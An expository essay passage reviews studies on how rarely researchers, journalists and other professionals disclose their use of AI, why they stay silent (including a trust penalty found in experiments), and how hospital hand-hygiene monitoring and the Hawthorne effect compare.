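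A later version of the study, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), compares this with earlier studies that put AI use at 28% to 76%. The compliance rate would be about 20% if authors used AI on 28% of the manuscripts, and 7.5% if they used it on 76%. The true figure may fall outside even this wide range. Surveys usually count researchers who have used AI at all, and someone who used it last year may not have used it on a given manuscript. But the average BMJ manuscript had almost nine authors, any of whom could have used AI, and only one fills in the form.

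The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and 12 other medical journals, began asking authors in 2023 whether they had used AI. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts. The share rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025, and their later reply, *Author AI Disclosure*, gives rates of up to 6%. Part of this rise may reflect wider use of AI. A survey by the publisher Wiley, which Cokyasar cites, found that 84% of researchers used AI in their work in August 2025, up from 57% a year earlier.

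Authors declared AI use to the editors of *JAMA Network Open* in 4.1% of the manuscripts they submitted. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgements of the 7,251 articles the journal published between January 2022 and March 2025 for the names of AI tools. Readers could see a disclosure of AI help with writing in only 15 articles, or 0.2%.

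Differences in the periods and uses of AI covered do not seem to explain the whole gap between the two figures. If all 15 disclosures appeared in the last 12 months of the search, and the journal published at a steady pace, the rate for those months would be about 0.7%. Across the JAMA Network, 58% of declared uses involved editing or drafting, and counting only those uses would reduce the 4.1% to about 2.4%. After both adjustments, submitted manuscripts were still more than three times as likely as published articles to have a disclosure. Editors may have rejected a larger share of the manuscripts that used AI, the search may have missed less common tools, or some authors may have told the editors but not the readers.

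### The share of AI users who disclose

The percentages so far are shares of all papers, most of which may not have needed a disclosure. To estimate compliance more closely, some researchers look for texts with signs of AI use, then check how many have a disclosure.

Wolfrath and colleagues ran the same 7,251 articles through the detector Originality.AI, which flagged 195 as more than 10% AI-generated. Only six of these, or 3.1%, had a disclosure. The detector also missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed AI use. These misses would not bias the 3.1% if the detector missed the same proportion of undisclosed cases. False alarms matter more, because they add articles with no AI use to disclose. If a third of the 195 were false alarms, the rate would be 4.6%. Both estimates are based on only six articles with disclosures.

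In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to the 10 journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). It flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024 but only 10% of methods sections, so the estimate of AI use depends heavily on which part of a manuscript researchers test. False alarms were rare, with the detector flagging 0.22% of abstracts from 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Like He and Bu, however, they could not distinguish text that AI had generated from text it had translated or edited.

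*AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% of AACR authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required it. The wording suggests that this is a percentage of the authors whose text an AI detector flagged. If so, AACR detected AI use by at least four times as many authors as disclosed it.

Newspapers disclose AI use about as rarely as *JAMA Network Open*. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector Pangram, whose maker employs some of the researchers, flagged 9.1% of the articles as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure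 in seven (3.5%).

This 3.5% may not represent all flagged articles, because a newspaper that publishes hundreds of them counts only once. Advance Publications, for instance, uses AI for most of its weather reports and discloses it in some of them. The figure also isn't a compliance rate, because most of the 193 articles without a disclosure broke no published rule. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, two banned it, and 12 had policies that allowed it. One of these policies, for example, requires journalists to disclose AI use and its limitations to readers. Some newspapers may also have had internal rules.

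Researchers can also measure disclosure without detectors, by asking people directly. In a survey of eating disorder researchers, *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, 35 of the 110 who used generative AI in their research (31.8%) said they had disclosed it. Thirteen of the others said that no journal, conference or funder had required them to. Without those 13, the rate would be 36%. The survey's estimate is the highest of these, perhaps because it counts anyone who disclosed AI use once, even if they didn't disclose it in later papers.

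These estimates range from about 2.5% in He and Bu's study to about a third. WHO's average for hand hygiene compliance before any campaign was 38.7%, but that figure comes mostly from direct observation, so the comparison does not show that writers comply less than nurses.

Disclosure is even harder to measure among lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged text as AI-generated in about 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied people who represent themselves in federal court and found signs of AI drafting in 13.9% of the complaints they wrote without a standard form after generative AI became widely available. Neither figure measures how many filings disclosed AI use, and people who represent themselves are generally not professionals. According to the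 National Law Review, individual judges set their own disclosure rules, so a researcher calculating a compliance rate would have to match each filing with the rule its judge had in place when it was filed.

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on older parliamentary texts and AI-generated versions of them. They found a steady rise in undisclosed AI use in the British and Swedish parliaments from 2022 onwards. The guidelines for members are vague, so it is unclear how many of the flagged texts required disclosure.

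### Why the figures range from 0.1% to 64%

The table lists the studies that measured disclosures as a share of all texts.

| Study | Texts | Where the disclosure appeared | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Articles in leading journals, 2023 to early 2025 | Methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | *JAMA Network Open* articles, 2022 to 2025 | Acknowledgements | 0.2% |
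| Ans and colleagues | Medical education articles, 2025 | Anywhere in the article | 2.5% |
| Perlis and colleagues | JAMA Network submissions, 2023 to 2025 | Answer to the journal's question | 2.7% |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles, 2025 | Anywhere except the references | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | BMJ submissions, 2024 | Answer to the journal's question | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | Paper | 40% |
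| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Submissions to ICLR 2026 | Paper | 64% |

Within a single study, the disclosure rate changes fairly little depending on which uses of AI researchers count. Counting only help with the text lowers the medical education figure from 2.5% to at most 1.5%, and counting only writing improvement lowers the BMJ figure from 5.7% to 5.0%. Changing which uses a rule covers could have a much larger effect. Nearly all ICLR disclosures mention polishing, so if the conference exempted it, many authors might have nothing to disclose.

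Where researchers look for disclosure statements matters more, as the gap between submissions and published articles at *JAMA Network Open* suggests. Rejections probably explain some of that gap. AACR editors rejected manuscripts before peer review substantially more often when they contained AI-generated text. A count of published articles therefore misses some of the AI use that editors see, and any disclosures in the rejected manuscripts.

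It is difficult to tell how much a direct question increases disclosure. The BMJ and JAMA journals, which ask every author, have higher disclosure rates than He and Bu found, but they also record the answers so that nobody has to search for them. Elsevier's separate declaration also both reminds authors to disclose and makes disclosures easier to find. None of these studies compared the same journal before and after it introduced a question. Asking alone also can't explain the highest rates, because over 94% of BMJ authors answered the question without disclosing any AI use.

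Disclosure rose over time in every study that tracked it, so the date of a study matters. The engineering data suggest that growing AI use was not the only reason for the rise. Cokyasar counted 31 words that language models tend to overuse, such as "underscore" and "intricate", and compared their frequency with the trend before ChatGPT. In 2024 they appeared 24.7 more times per 10,000 words than the trend predicted. In 2025 the excess was 28.4, a rise of 15%. The share of articles with a disclosure more than tripled over the same period, which could mean that a growing proportion of authors who used AI disclosed it. But some of these words became less common during 2025, perhaps because the models changed or authors learned to avoid them, so AI use may have grown faster than the word counts suggest.

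The effect of the field is the hardest to isolate. Only the two computer science conferences had disclosure rates above 10%, perhaps because computer scientists use AI more than doctors do or worry less about admitting it. But the conferences also had their own policies and instructions, and their rates differed by 24 percentage points. Cokyasar's sample included journals in computer networks and general computer science, yet only 1.4% of the articles from IEEE, a major publisher in these areas, had a disclosure in 2025.

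To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many authors used AI at each journal or conference. A journal could estimate this by anonymously surveying a random sample of authors after it had decided on their manuscripts. It would ask whether they had used AI on that manuscript and for which tasks, then compare the totals with the disclosures from the same group. Some authors would still give false answers, but they would have less reason to once the decision was made.

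## Why professionals stay silent about AI use

Hospitals can deal with many of the reasons why staff skip hand hygiene, for example by putting hand rub within reach. Their methods are likely to help with AI disclosure only if professionals also stay silent for reasons that outside measures can change. Someone who breaks a disclosure rule may have:

- not known the rule, or not noticed that a tool used AI;
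- forgotten, or lacked the time;
- considered the use too minor to count;
- hidden it to avoid a cost, such as a reviewer's disapproval.

Training and reminders may help people who don't know the rule or forget it, but they will do little for someone who has decided that silence is safer.

### Reasons professionals give

*Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, the survey of eating disorder researchers, has the most detailed figures. The 75 AI users who had not disclosed their use could give more than one reason for not doing so.

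| Reason for not disclosing | Researchers | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| The use was too minor | 45 | 60.0% |
| Disclosure did not seem necessary | 42 | 56.0% |
| Unsure how or where to disclose | 14 | 18.7% |
| No journal, conference or funder required it | 13 | 17.3% |
| Another reason | 13 | 17.3% |
| Concern about how others would perceive it | 12 | 16.0% |
| Did not consider it until after publication | 2 | 2.7% |

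Most of these researchers said that their use of AI didn't matter, about one in six said they worried about other people's opinions, and hardly anyone said they forgot. These answers may understate fear, because it is easier to call a use minor than to admit to being afraid. A researcher can also have both reasons, since fearing the consequences of disclosure gives her a motive to decide that her use was too small to mention.

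Avi Staiman, whose company provides services to academic authors, says he has trained over 30,000 researchers across Europe and often asks them why they don't report AI use. He writes in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that their main reason is fear that someone will hold it against them, and a single hostile editor or reviewer may be enough to get a paper rejected. Staiman gives no count of the answers, so his ranking is an impression. But he also reports a surge in requests to remove the signs of AI from texts, which forgetfulness can't explain.

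Staiman's other examples are more innocent. Microsoft has built its assistant Copilot into search, email and documents, so authors can use AI without being fully aware of it. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report using AI for tasks he could have done himself. Many readers would agree, since Fang and colleagues found that readers are less likely to want disclosure in such cases.

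Some researchers oppose mandatory disclosure on principle. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, argue that mandatory disclosure of writing help has drifted from its original justifications, which were to stop researchers from taking credit for a machine's work, let others evaluate a manuscript critically and help editors judge submissions. An author who agrees may leave out a disclosure because she thinks the rule is wrong, and a reminder won't change her mind.

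Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing* reports that a 2025 *Nature* survey of about 5,000 researchers found widespread uncertainty about which uses require disclosure. But uncertainty doesn't explain all of the silence. Ans and colleagues report that, in the same survey, 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they had not but would be willing to. Forgetting can't explain that willingness, and writing a whole section is not a minor use. Some of the 47% may consider it acceptable, though, so their answers don't show that they would be hiding anything.

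*Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* (Mizrak, Mert and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 564 employees of consulting and other professional firms in Türkiye. Anxiety about disclosing AI use and fear of seeming less competent were the strongest predictors of hiding it, while employees who considered their firm's official AI tools adequate hid it less. The study measured everything in one survey, so it can't show which came first. Hiding AI use may itself make people anxious.

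For *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) collected 52 complete responses, mainly from heavy AI users in their own professional networks. One respondent wrote, "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Another was proud of the work but felt the need to be careful because "there is a stigma". Some would tell colleagues but not clients. Respondents' willingness to disclose depended more on the attitudes of the people around them than on pride in the work. The sample is too small and unusual to show how common any of this is, but it shows that people can hide AI use they aren't ashamed of.

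### Experiments on the trust penalty

These fears are harder to remove because they have some basis. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments in which participants judged supervisors, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. Ober reports that students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

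A percentage fall on a rating scale depends partly on where the scale starts, so it helps to compare the difference with the usual spread of answers. Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) reports a follow-up experiment in which 94 people were asked to imagine working in a warehouse and shown a letter from the managing director dismissing a coworker. One group saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who saw no disclosure would trust the director more than a randomly chosen person who saw it about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure had no effect.

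With only 94 participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.87 standard deviations. People may also particularly dislike the use of AI for a dismissal letter, but the original experiments found a penalty for more ordinary work too.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a mandate may not protect the people who comply with it. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology or believed AI to be accurate, but it did not disappear.

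Participants lost even more trust when a third party exposed the AI use than when the writer disclosed it. Writers therefore do better to disclose if they expect to be caught, but otherwise have a reason to stay silent.

### What colleagues and employers think of AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each one. In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to consider them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell others which tool they had used.

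The second experiment suggests that they were right to worry. Reif and colleagues asked 1,215 people to rate hypothetical employees who had received help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. The participants rated AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups, regardless of the employee's age, gender or job. The penalty therefore seems to come from using AI rather than from needing help.

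The penalty had limits in the other two experiments. When 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, those who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. Their pay depended on how well the candidate performed, so they had a reason to choose carefully. In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for different tasks. The penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails, and participants considered AI users a slightly better fit for it. The penalty for professional writing is therefore hard to predict, because the work is digital but many people still expect the author to do it alone.

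These participants learned about the AI use from a description, so the experiments measured the social penalty for being known to use AI, not the penalty for choosing to disclose it. The participants had also never met the people they judged, and Reif told Dolan that the effects might be weaker among colleagues who know each other.

Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent tested whether a good reputation protects people who disclose that they used AI. All participants heard the same short piece of video game music. The researchers told some of them that the Oscar-winning composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. Some participants in each group also learned that the composer had collaborated with AI. Carnevale (2026) reports in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* that disclosure damaged both composers'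 reputations. The only advantage of Zimmer's fame was that listeners assumed he had relied less on AI than the student had.

In the second experiment, participants evaluated an advertising employee with a strong reputation for creativity. In three versions, the employee said that he or she used AI for creative work, used it only for administrative tasks, or avoided it because creativity should come from one's own thoughts and experiences. In a fourth, the employee didn't mention AI. Disclosing AI use hurt the employee's reputation, but denying it helped no more than saying nothing. The comment about where creativity should come from may have irritated some participants, so a plain statement that no AI was used might have fared better.

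If the result holds for professional writing, people who don't use AI have little reason to say so. Their silence then looks the same as that of someone hiding AI use. A journal can rule out silence by asking every author about AI, but authors who falsely deny using it still avoid the penalty unless they are caught.

Professionals face similar penalties in their own fields. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues asked reviewers to evaluate code written by an engineer. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, although the code was identical. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less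 warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them.

### Whether the penalty will fade

Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure lowers trust because AI use still seems unusual. In their account, observers first notice that someone has departed from the normal way of working, then start to doubt that person's commitment and sincerity. In the warehouse experiment, participants rated the director's methods as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic, when he disclosed using ChatGPT. But the researchers measured these impressions without varying them separately, so the order in which they form remains a theory. If the theory is correct, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes normal.

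Other evidence suggests that familiarity with AI may not reduce the penalty for disclosing its use. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. In the study of family doctors, the penalty was stronger among younger participants. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) found in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* that people rated creative writing lower if they believed an AI model had written or helped write it, and that the penalty persisted despite several attempts to reduce it. Professional texts may be different, since readers of a court filing or a medical paper probably care less about self-expression than readers of a poem. Even so, an institution that introduces a disclosure rule today can't assume that familiarity will soon remove the penalty.

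### Readers who have to guess

In many of these experiments, participants who saw no disclosure had little reason to suspect AI, but this may become less common as readers grow more suspicious. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with training in statistics or computer science to rate abstracts of machine learning papers. Each paper had its original abstract, a version edited by the model Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the full paper. One group knew which kind of abstract they were reading, and the other had to guess.

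Participants who had to guess were right 36% of the time, hardly better than the 33% expected by chance. They thought AI had written or edited 18 of the 32 original abstracts, all of which predated ChatGPT. An author who didn't use AI and says nothing about it can therefore still be suspected of using it.

The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
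|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

None of the averages in the guessing group differed reliably from neutral, while all three in the informed group were positive. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that trust may depend more on disclosure than on whether AI wrote the text. Their figures support this for abstracts that people wrote themselves or had AI edit, but disclosure made almost no difference for abstracts written entirely by AI. The evidence for a benefit is also weaker than it first appears, because the statistical tests compared each average with neutral and did not compare the two groups with each other.

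Telling readers about AI use also changed what they paid attention to. Those who had to guess searched the text for signs of AI, and some drew opposite conclusions from the same features. Informed readers wrote more about whether the abstract gave enough results and explained what was new. When they chose among all three versions of an abstract, 55% preferred the edited one.

Several differences may explain why these readers did not punish disclosure. They judged abstracts, whereas Schilke and Reimann's participants mostly judged people. All of the abstract readers had used language models. Most importantly, the informed group received a label for every abstract, including the ones written without AI. In real life, a reader may see one disclosure among many papers that don't mention AI, so the honest author stands out. Disclosure may help when readers already wonder whether an author used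 AI, but hurt when the question hadn't occurred to them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even when participants already knew about the AI involvement.

Readers also voice such doubts outside experiments. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of containing AI-generated text. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. These figures cover only dissatisfied readers, so the share of all readers who suspect AI is probably much lower.

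News readers seem to want details about AI use that then lower their trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared news articles with different levels of detail about AI use. Participants' trust ratings and subscriptions fell when the disclosure was detailed, but not when it was a single line. Yet about two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted to be able to look up the details. A short disclosure with a link to the details might suit both groups, but a newspaper would have to test whether it also avoids the loss of trust.

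### Why hospital staff miss hand hygiene

Hospital staff also have several reasons for skipping hand hygiene, and the best evidence on one of them comes from electronic badges. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) covers 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals. Sensors recorded whether staff used soap or hand rub when they entered and left patients' rooms, for a total of over 13.7 million opportunities. About 65% of the caregivers were nurses and only 4% were physicians, according to Newswise's *Hospital Workers Wash Hands Less Frequently Toward End of Shift, Study Finds*.

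AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, reports in its 2015 summary that hand hygiene compliance was about 43% in the first hour of a 12-hour shift and 35% in the last. Using a statistical model, Dai and colleagues estimate an average decline of 8.7 percentage points. Compliance fell faster when the work was more intense. It recovered after longer breaks between shifts, especially among people whose compliance was low at the end of their previous shift.

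These caregivers complied less by the evening even though they knew the guidelines and knew that the badges were recording them. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death* describes hand cleaning as a secondary task. As people tire, they save their attention for what they consider their main job, such as treating the patient, and neglect secondary tasks. Workload probably also helps explain why compliance was lower in intensive care than in paediatrics in the study WHO cites.

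Fatigue still accounts for only a small part of the problem. Staff missed 57% of opportunities to clean their hands in the first hour, when they were fresh, and 65% in the last. If they had stayed as careful as at the start, they would have missed about an eighth fewer in the last hour. The remaining misses must have other causes, such as habit, forgetfulness, sore skin or a dispenser in the wrong place.

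Authors are less likely to suffer from this kind of fatigue. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that a nurse may have up to 100 occasions to clean her hands in a 12-hour shift. A scientist may submit only a few papers a year, though a journalist who publishes several articles a day is closer to the nurse. But each disclosure can take longer than cleaning one's hands. Staiman says that it can take hours under the strictest policies, some of which ask for records of every chatbot conversation, and authors often face the question at the end of a long submission form.

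Disclosing AI use differs from cleaning hands mainly because it can reduce trust in the professional's work. Cleaning hands takes time and can irritate the skin, but it gives a patient no reason to think less of the nurse. A disclosure may take only a minute to write and still lower a reviewer's opinion of the entire paper. Hospitals can remove much of the burden of hand cleaning by moving the hand rub closer to the bed. A shorter disclosure form saves authors a few minutes but doesn't reduce the loss of trust, and a more prominent disclosure might even increase it.

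Outside measures can still influence whether professionals disclose AI use. But for people who fear the penalty for disclosing, these measures would have to reduce that penalty or make silence riskier. Hospitals rarely had to consider this when they installed dispensers and put up posters to improve hand hygiene.

### How many missing disclosures are ordinary lapses

A defender of the comparison could argue that most missing disclosures are as innocent as a missed hand cleaning. Most disclosed AI use is polishing, which computer scientists rate among the uses that least need disclosure. The eating disorder researchers mostly said their use was minor or disclosure seemed unnecessary. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that He and Bu suggest stigma as a possible reason for the low disclosure rate they found, but counting disclosures can't show why the others are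 missing.

The BMJ journals' submission form asked every author about AI, so nobody could overlook the question. Authors still disclosed AI use far less often than earlier studies suggest they use it, so simple forgetfulness can't explain most of the gap. Some authors who filled in the form may not have known what their co-authors did, or may have assumed that grammar correction didn't count. Others may have knowingly given a false denial. The answers alone don't show which of these explanations applies.

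A journal could separate some of these causes by randomly giving authors one of three forms. The first would ask the usual question about AI. The second would list specific tasks, including grammar correction and the use of built-in assistants, and make clear that each one counts. The third would use the same list but promise that editors and reviewers would not see the answers until they had decided on the manuscript. After the decision, the journal would survey authors anonymously to estimate how many had used AI in ways the rule covered.

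Suppose the survey puts this figure at 40%, and the three forms produce disclosure rates of 6%, 18% and 30%. With the usual form, 34% of authors fail to make a required disclosure. The list raises disclosure by 12 percentage points, among people who had not realised that their use counted or had thought it too minor. The promise raises it by another 12, among people who feared the editors and reviewers. The remaining 10 points could be authors who did not believe the promise, feared their eventual readers or did not know what their co-authors had done. If the rates were 6%, 28% and 30% instead, most of the missing disclosures would be ordinary lapses, and the hospital methods would look much more likely to work.

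Journals could also look for concealment in their existing records. Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for women and older engineers. If fear also keeps scientists silent, and the penalty follows the same pattern in science, women and older authors should disclose less often than other authors who use AI in the same way. Forgetfulness would not obviously explain such a difference.

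## Monitoring and the effect of being watched

The third premise of the comparison with hospitals is that someone can observe whether people comply. Monitoring means recording whether people carry out a duty. It differs from feedback, which tells people the result, and from sanctions, which penalise those who fall short. A hospital can monitor staff without giving feedback or imposing sanctions, for example by counting how often they press a dispenser and keeping the totals to itself.

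Monitoring compliance can raise it, because people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. Hospital researchers usually call this observer effect the Hawthorne effect. A large effect is good for patients while the auditor is on the ward, but it makes the auditor's figures a poor guide to compliance during the rest of the day.

### Human auditors and automatic counts

Australian public hospitals must have human auditors watch staff clean their hands. The national programme expects at least 70% compliance, and the public can look up the results online. *Hand hygiene compliance rates* (2018) compares these audits with automatic counts at one large teaching hospital. Auditors watched a medical ward and a surgical ward for 20 minutes a day, while electronic dispensers recorded hand rub use 24 hours a day.

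The lead researcher, Mary-Louise McLaws, said that compliance fell from 94% to 30% once the auditors had finished (Shih, 2018, *Study shows hospital hand hygiene rates may be worse than reported*). These figures match the medical ward in 2015, which had the widest gap: the auditors' rate was 64 percentage points above the automatic rate, up from 55 the year before. On the surgical ward, the gap was 32 points in 2014 and 31 in 2015. The auditors' rate there was 1.6 times the automatic rate, so the two must have been roughly 85% and 53%.

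Lindsay Grayson, the director of Hand Hygiene Australia, rejected similar findings by McLaws from a Sydney hospital. He objected in OHS Career's *Hospital awash with poor hygiene* that her method measures how often staff use hand rub, not how often they should. *Evaluating automatic hand hygiene monitoring systems* (Tseng, He and colleagues, 2022) gives this objection some support. The Australian dispensers counted hand cleaning but could not detect the opportunities for it, so the researchers estimated those from separate human observation. If the observers came on busy days, the estimate would be too high for the rest of the year, and compliance would look too low.

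An overestimate of opportunities could explain the whole gap on the medical ward only if staff had less than a third of the opportunities that the researchers assumed. They would then have complied 94% of the time all day. On the surgical ward, an estimate 60% too high would be enough. Other errors would make the automatic rate too high, because the dispensers could not tell staff from visitors.

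*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test, because it used the same equipment to measure compliance with and without an observer. In two rooms of a São Paulo intensive care unit, infrared cameras detected when staff touched the patient or nearby equipment, and electronic dispensers recorded whether they cleaned their hands. When a human observer was present, the observer recorded 64.7% compliance and the electronic system 70.6%, so the two methods roughly agreed. Without an observer, the electronic system recorded 40.3%, 30 points lower.

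Different ways of counting can't explain that drop, but the audit may not be the only cause. The observers were off-duty doctors in uniform who kept their purpose secret, and as far as they knew, the staff never found out. Staff may still have been more careful with an extra doctor in the room. The observers also came for at most 15 minutes a day, while the cameras covered all shifts.

### How far the effect reaches

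The observer effect may extend only as far as the auditor can see. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), by Srigley and colleagues, covers eight months in two hospital units, where a tracking system recorded every use of soap and hand rub and the auditors' movements. Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, while they used those out of sight 1.48 times an hour over the same period. A week earlier, they had used the dispensers that were in sight 1.07 times an hour.

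The hand-cleaning rate was still only 1.50 in the few minutes before auditors appeared, which suggests that the increase did not come from their arriving at busy times. The auditors came unannounced but wore white lab coats, and they typically stayed out of patients' rooms (Medical Xpress (2014)). Inside the rooms, hand cleaning did not change significantly. The study counted hand cleaning rather than compliance, so some of the extra cleaning in the corridor may have been for show.

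The effect of being watched also fades quickly. Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found in *Out of sight, out of mind* that an auditor's presence on a transplant ward raised hand cleaning in the nearest room about 2.5-fold, from 3.98 to 9.86 times an hour. The increase was smaller farther away and did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

Staff in a German intensive care unit cleaned their hands less often when no one was observing them. The hospital had spent years on training, reminders and feedback, and staff complied on 70% of opportunities while a student observed them. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, estimate from hand rub use that the rate without an observer was about 53%. The averages they report, 3.9 uses per patient per hour with an observer and 2.6 without, would put it lower, at about 47%. When a well-known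 hygiene specialist observed the same unit, compliance was between 80% and 85%. The staff knew when to clean their hands, since they did it when watched, so more training would probably have achieved little.

The observer effect varies too much between studies for hospitals to correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every audit. Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies and found effects ranging from −6.9% to 65.3%. In one intensive care study, the effect was only 4.2%, far below the drop in São Paulo. The studies varied in quality, so some of this range may come from their methods rather than from real differences between wards.

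### Observers whom staff don't notice

Some hospitals try to avoid the observer effect by keeping their auditors' identities secret, but staff soon recognise them. Livorsi, Goedken and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, spoke to 108 staff at ten American veterans' hospitals. One hospital used students as auditors, and staff worked out who they were after about a month. At another, a nurse who saw the auditors coming went into a patient's room to tell her colleagues to wash their hands. Some staff called the auditors "spies". The researchers' own audits at nine of the hospitals found compliance rates of 49.8% when staff entered a room and 63.9% when they left. The hospitals' own figures were consistently and substantially higher.

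A hidden auditor may also miss most of the relevant situations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Is it possible to truly observe compliance to WHO's 5 Moments* describes a study in which observers stood outside patients' rooms to protect privacy and avoid influencing staff. They could see the situations covered by the Five Moments only 32.3% of the time.

Video avoids some of these problems. Livshiz-Riven, Azulay and colleagues (2022), in *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance*, used it in a 16-bed intensive care unit in Beer Sheva, Israel. Staff knew that someone might be watching through the cameras, but not when. The study had three phases:

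| Phase | How the researchers observed staff | Opportunities | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Covert video | 357 | 41.5% |
| From January 2018 | Observer present, with immediate verbal feedback | 213 | 64.8% |
| From January 2018 | Observer present, without verbal feedback | 494 | 63.8% |
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Covert video | 700 | 42.0% |

Compliance was more than 20 points higher with an observer present, whether or not the observer gave feedback, and fell to its original level when the researchers returned to video. The observer's presence therefore seems to explain most of the increase. But visits with and without feedback took place in the same unit over the same months, so advice from one observer could have affected how staff behaved in front of another.

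The overall rate also doesn't show that compliance rose in some situations and fell in others. Compliance before aseptic procedures, which the feedback had emphasised, rose from 13% to 52% on video, and compliance after exposure to body fluids rose from 25% to 48%. Compliance before touching a patient fell from 55% to 33%, and after touching the patient's surroundings from 58% to 30%. The feedback may have redirected attention without increasing it. But some of these rates are based on only 30 to 50 opportunities, and the last phase extended into the Covid-19 pandemic.

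### Electronic badges

If staff comply mainly while someone is watching, a hospital could monitor them continuously. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied 71 hospital units that gave staff electronic badges, which recorded whether each person used a dispenser when they should have. The data cover about 20 million hand hygiene opportunities among more than 5,200 caregivers in 42 hospitals over three and a half years.

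The units introduced the badges at different times, so the researchers could separate the effect of the badges from general trends, such as those caused by a public campaign, as in a stepped-wedge trial. But the starting dates were not random, and all the hospitals had chosen to use the system, so the results may not apply to less willing ones.

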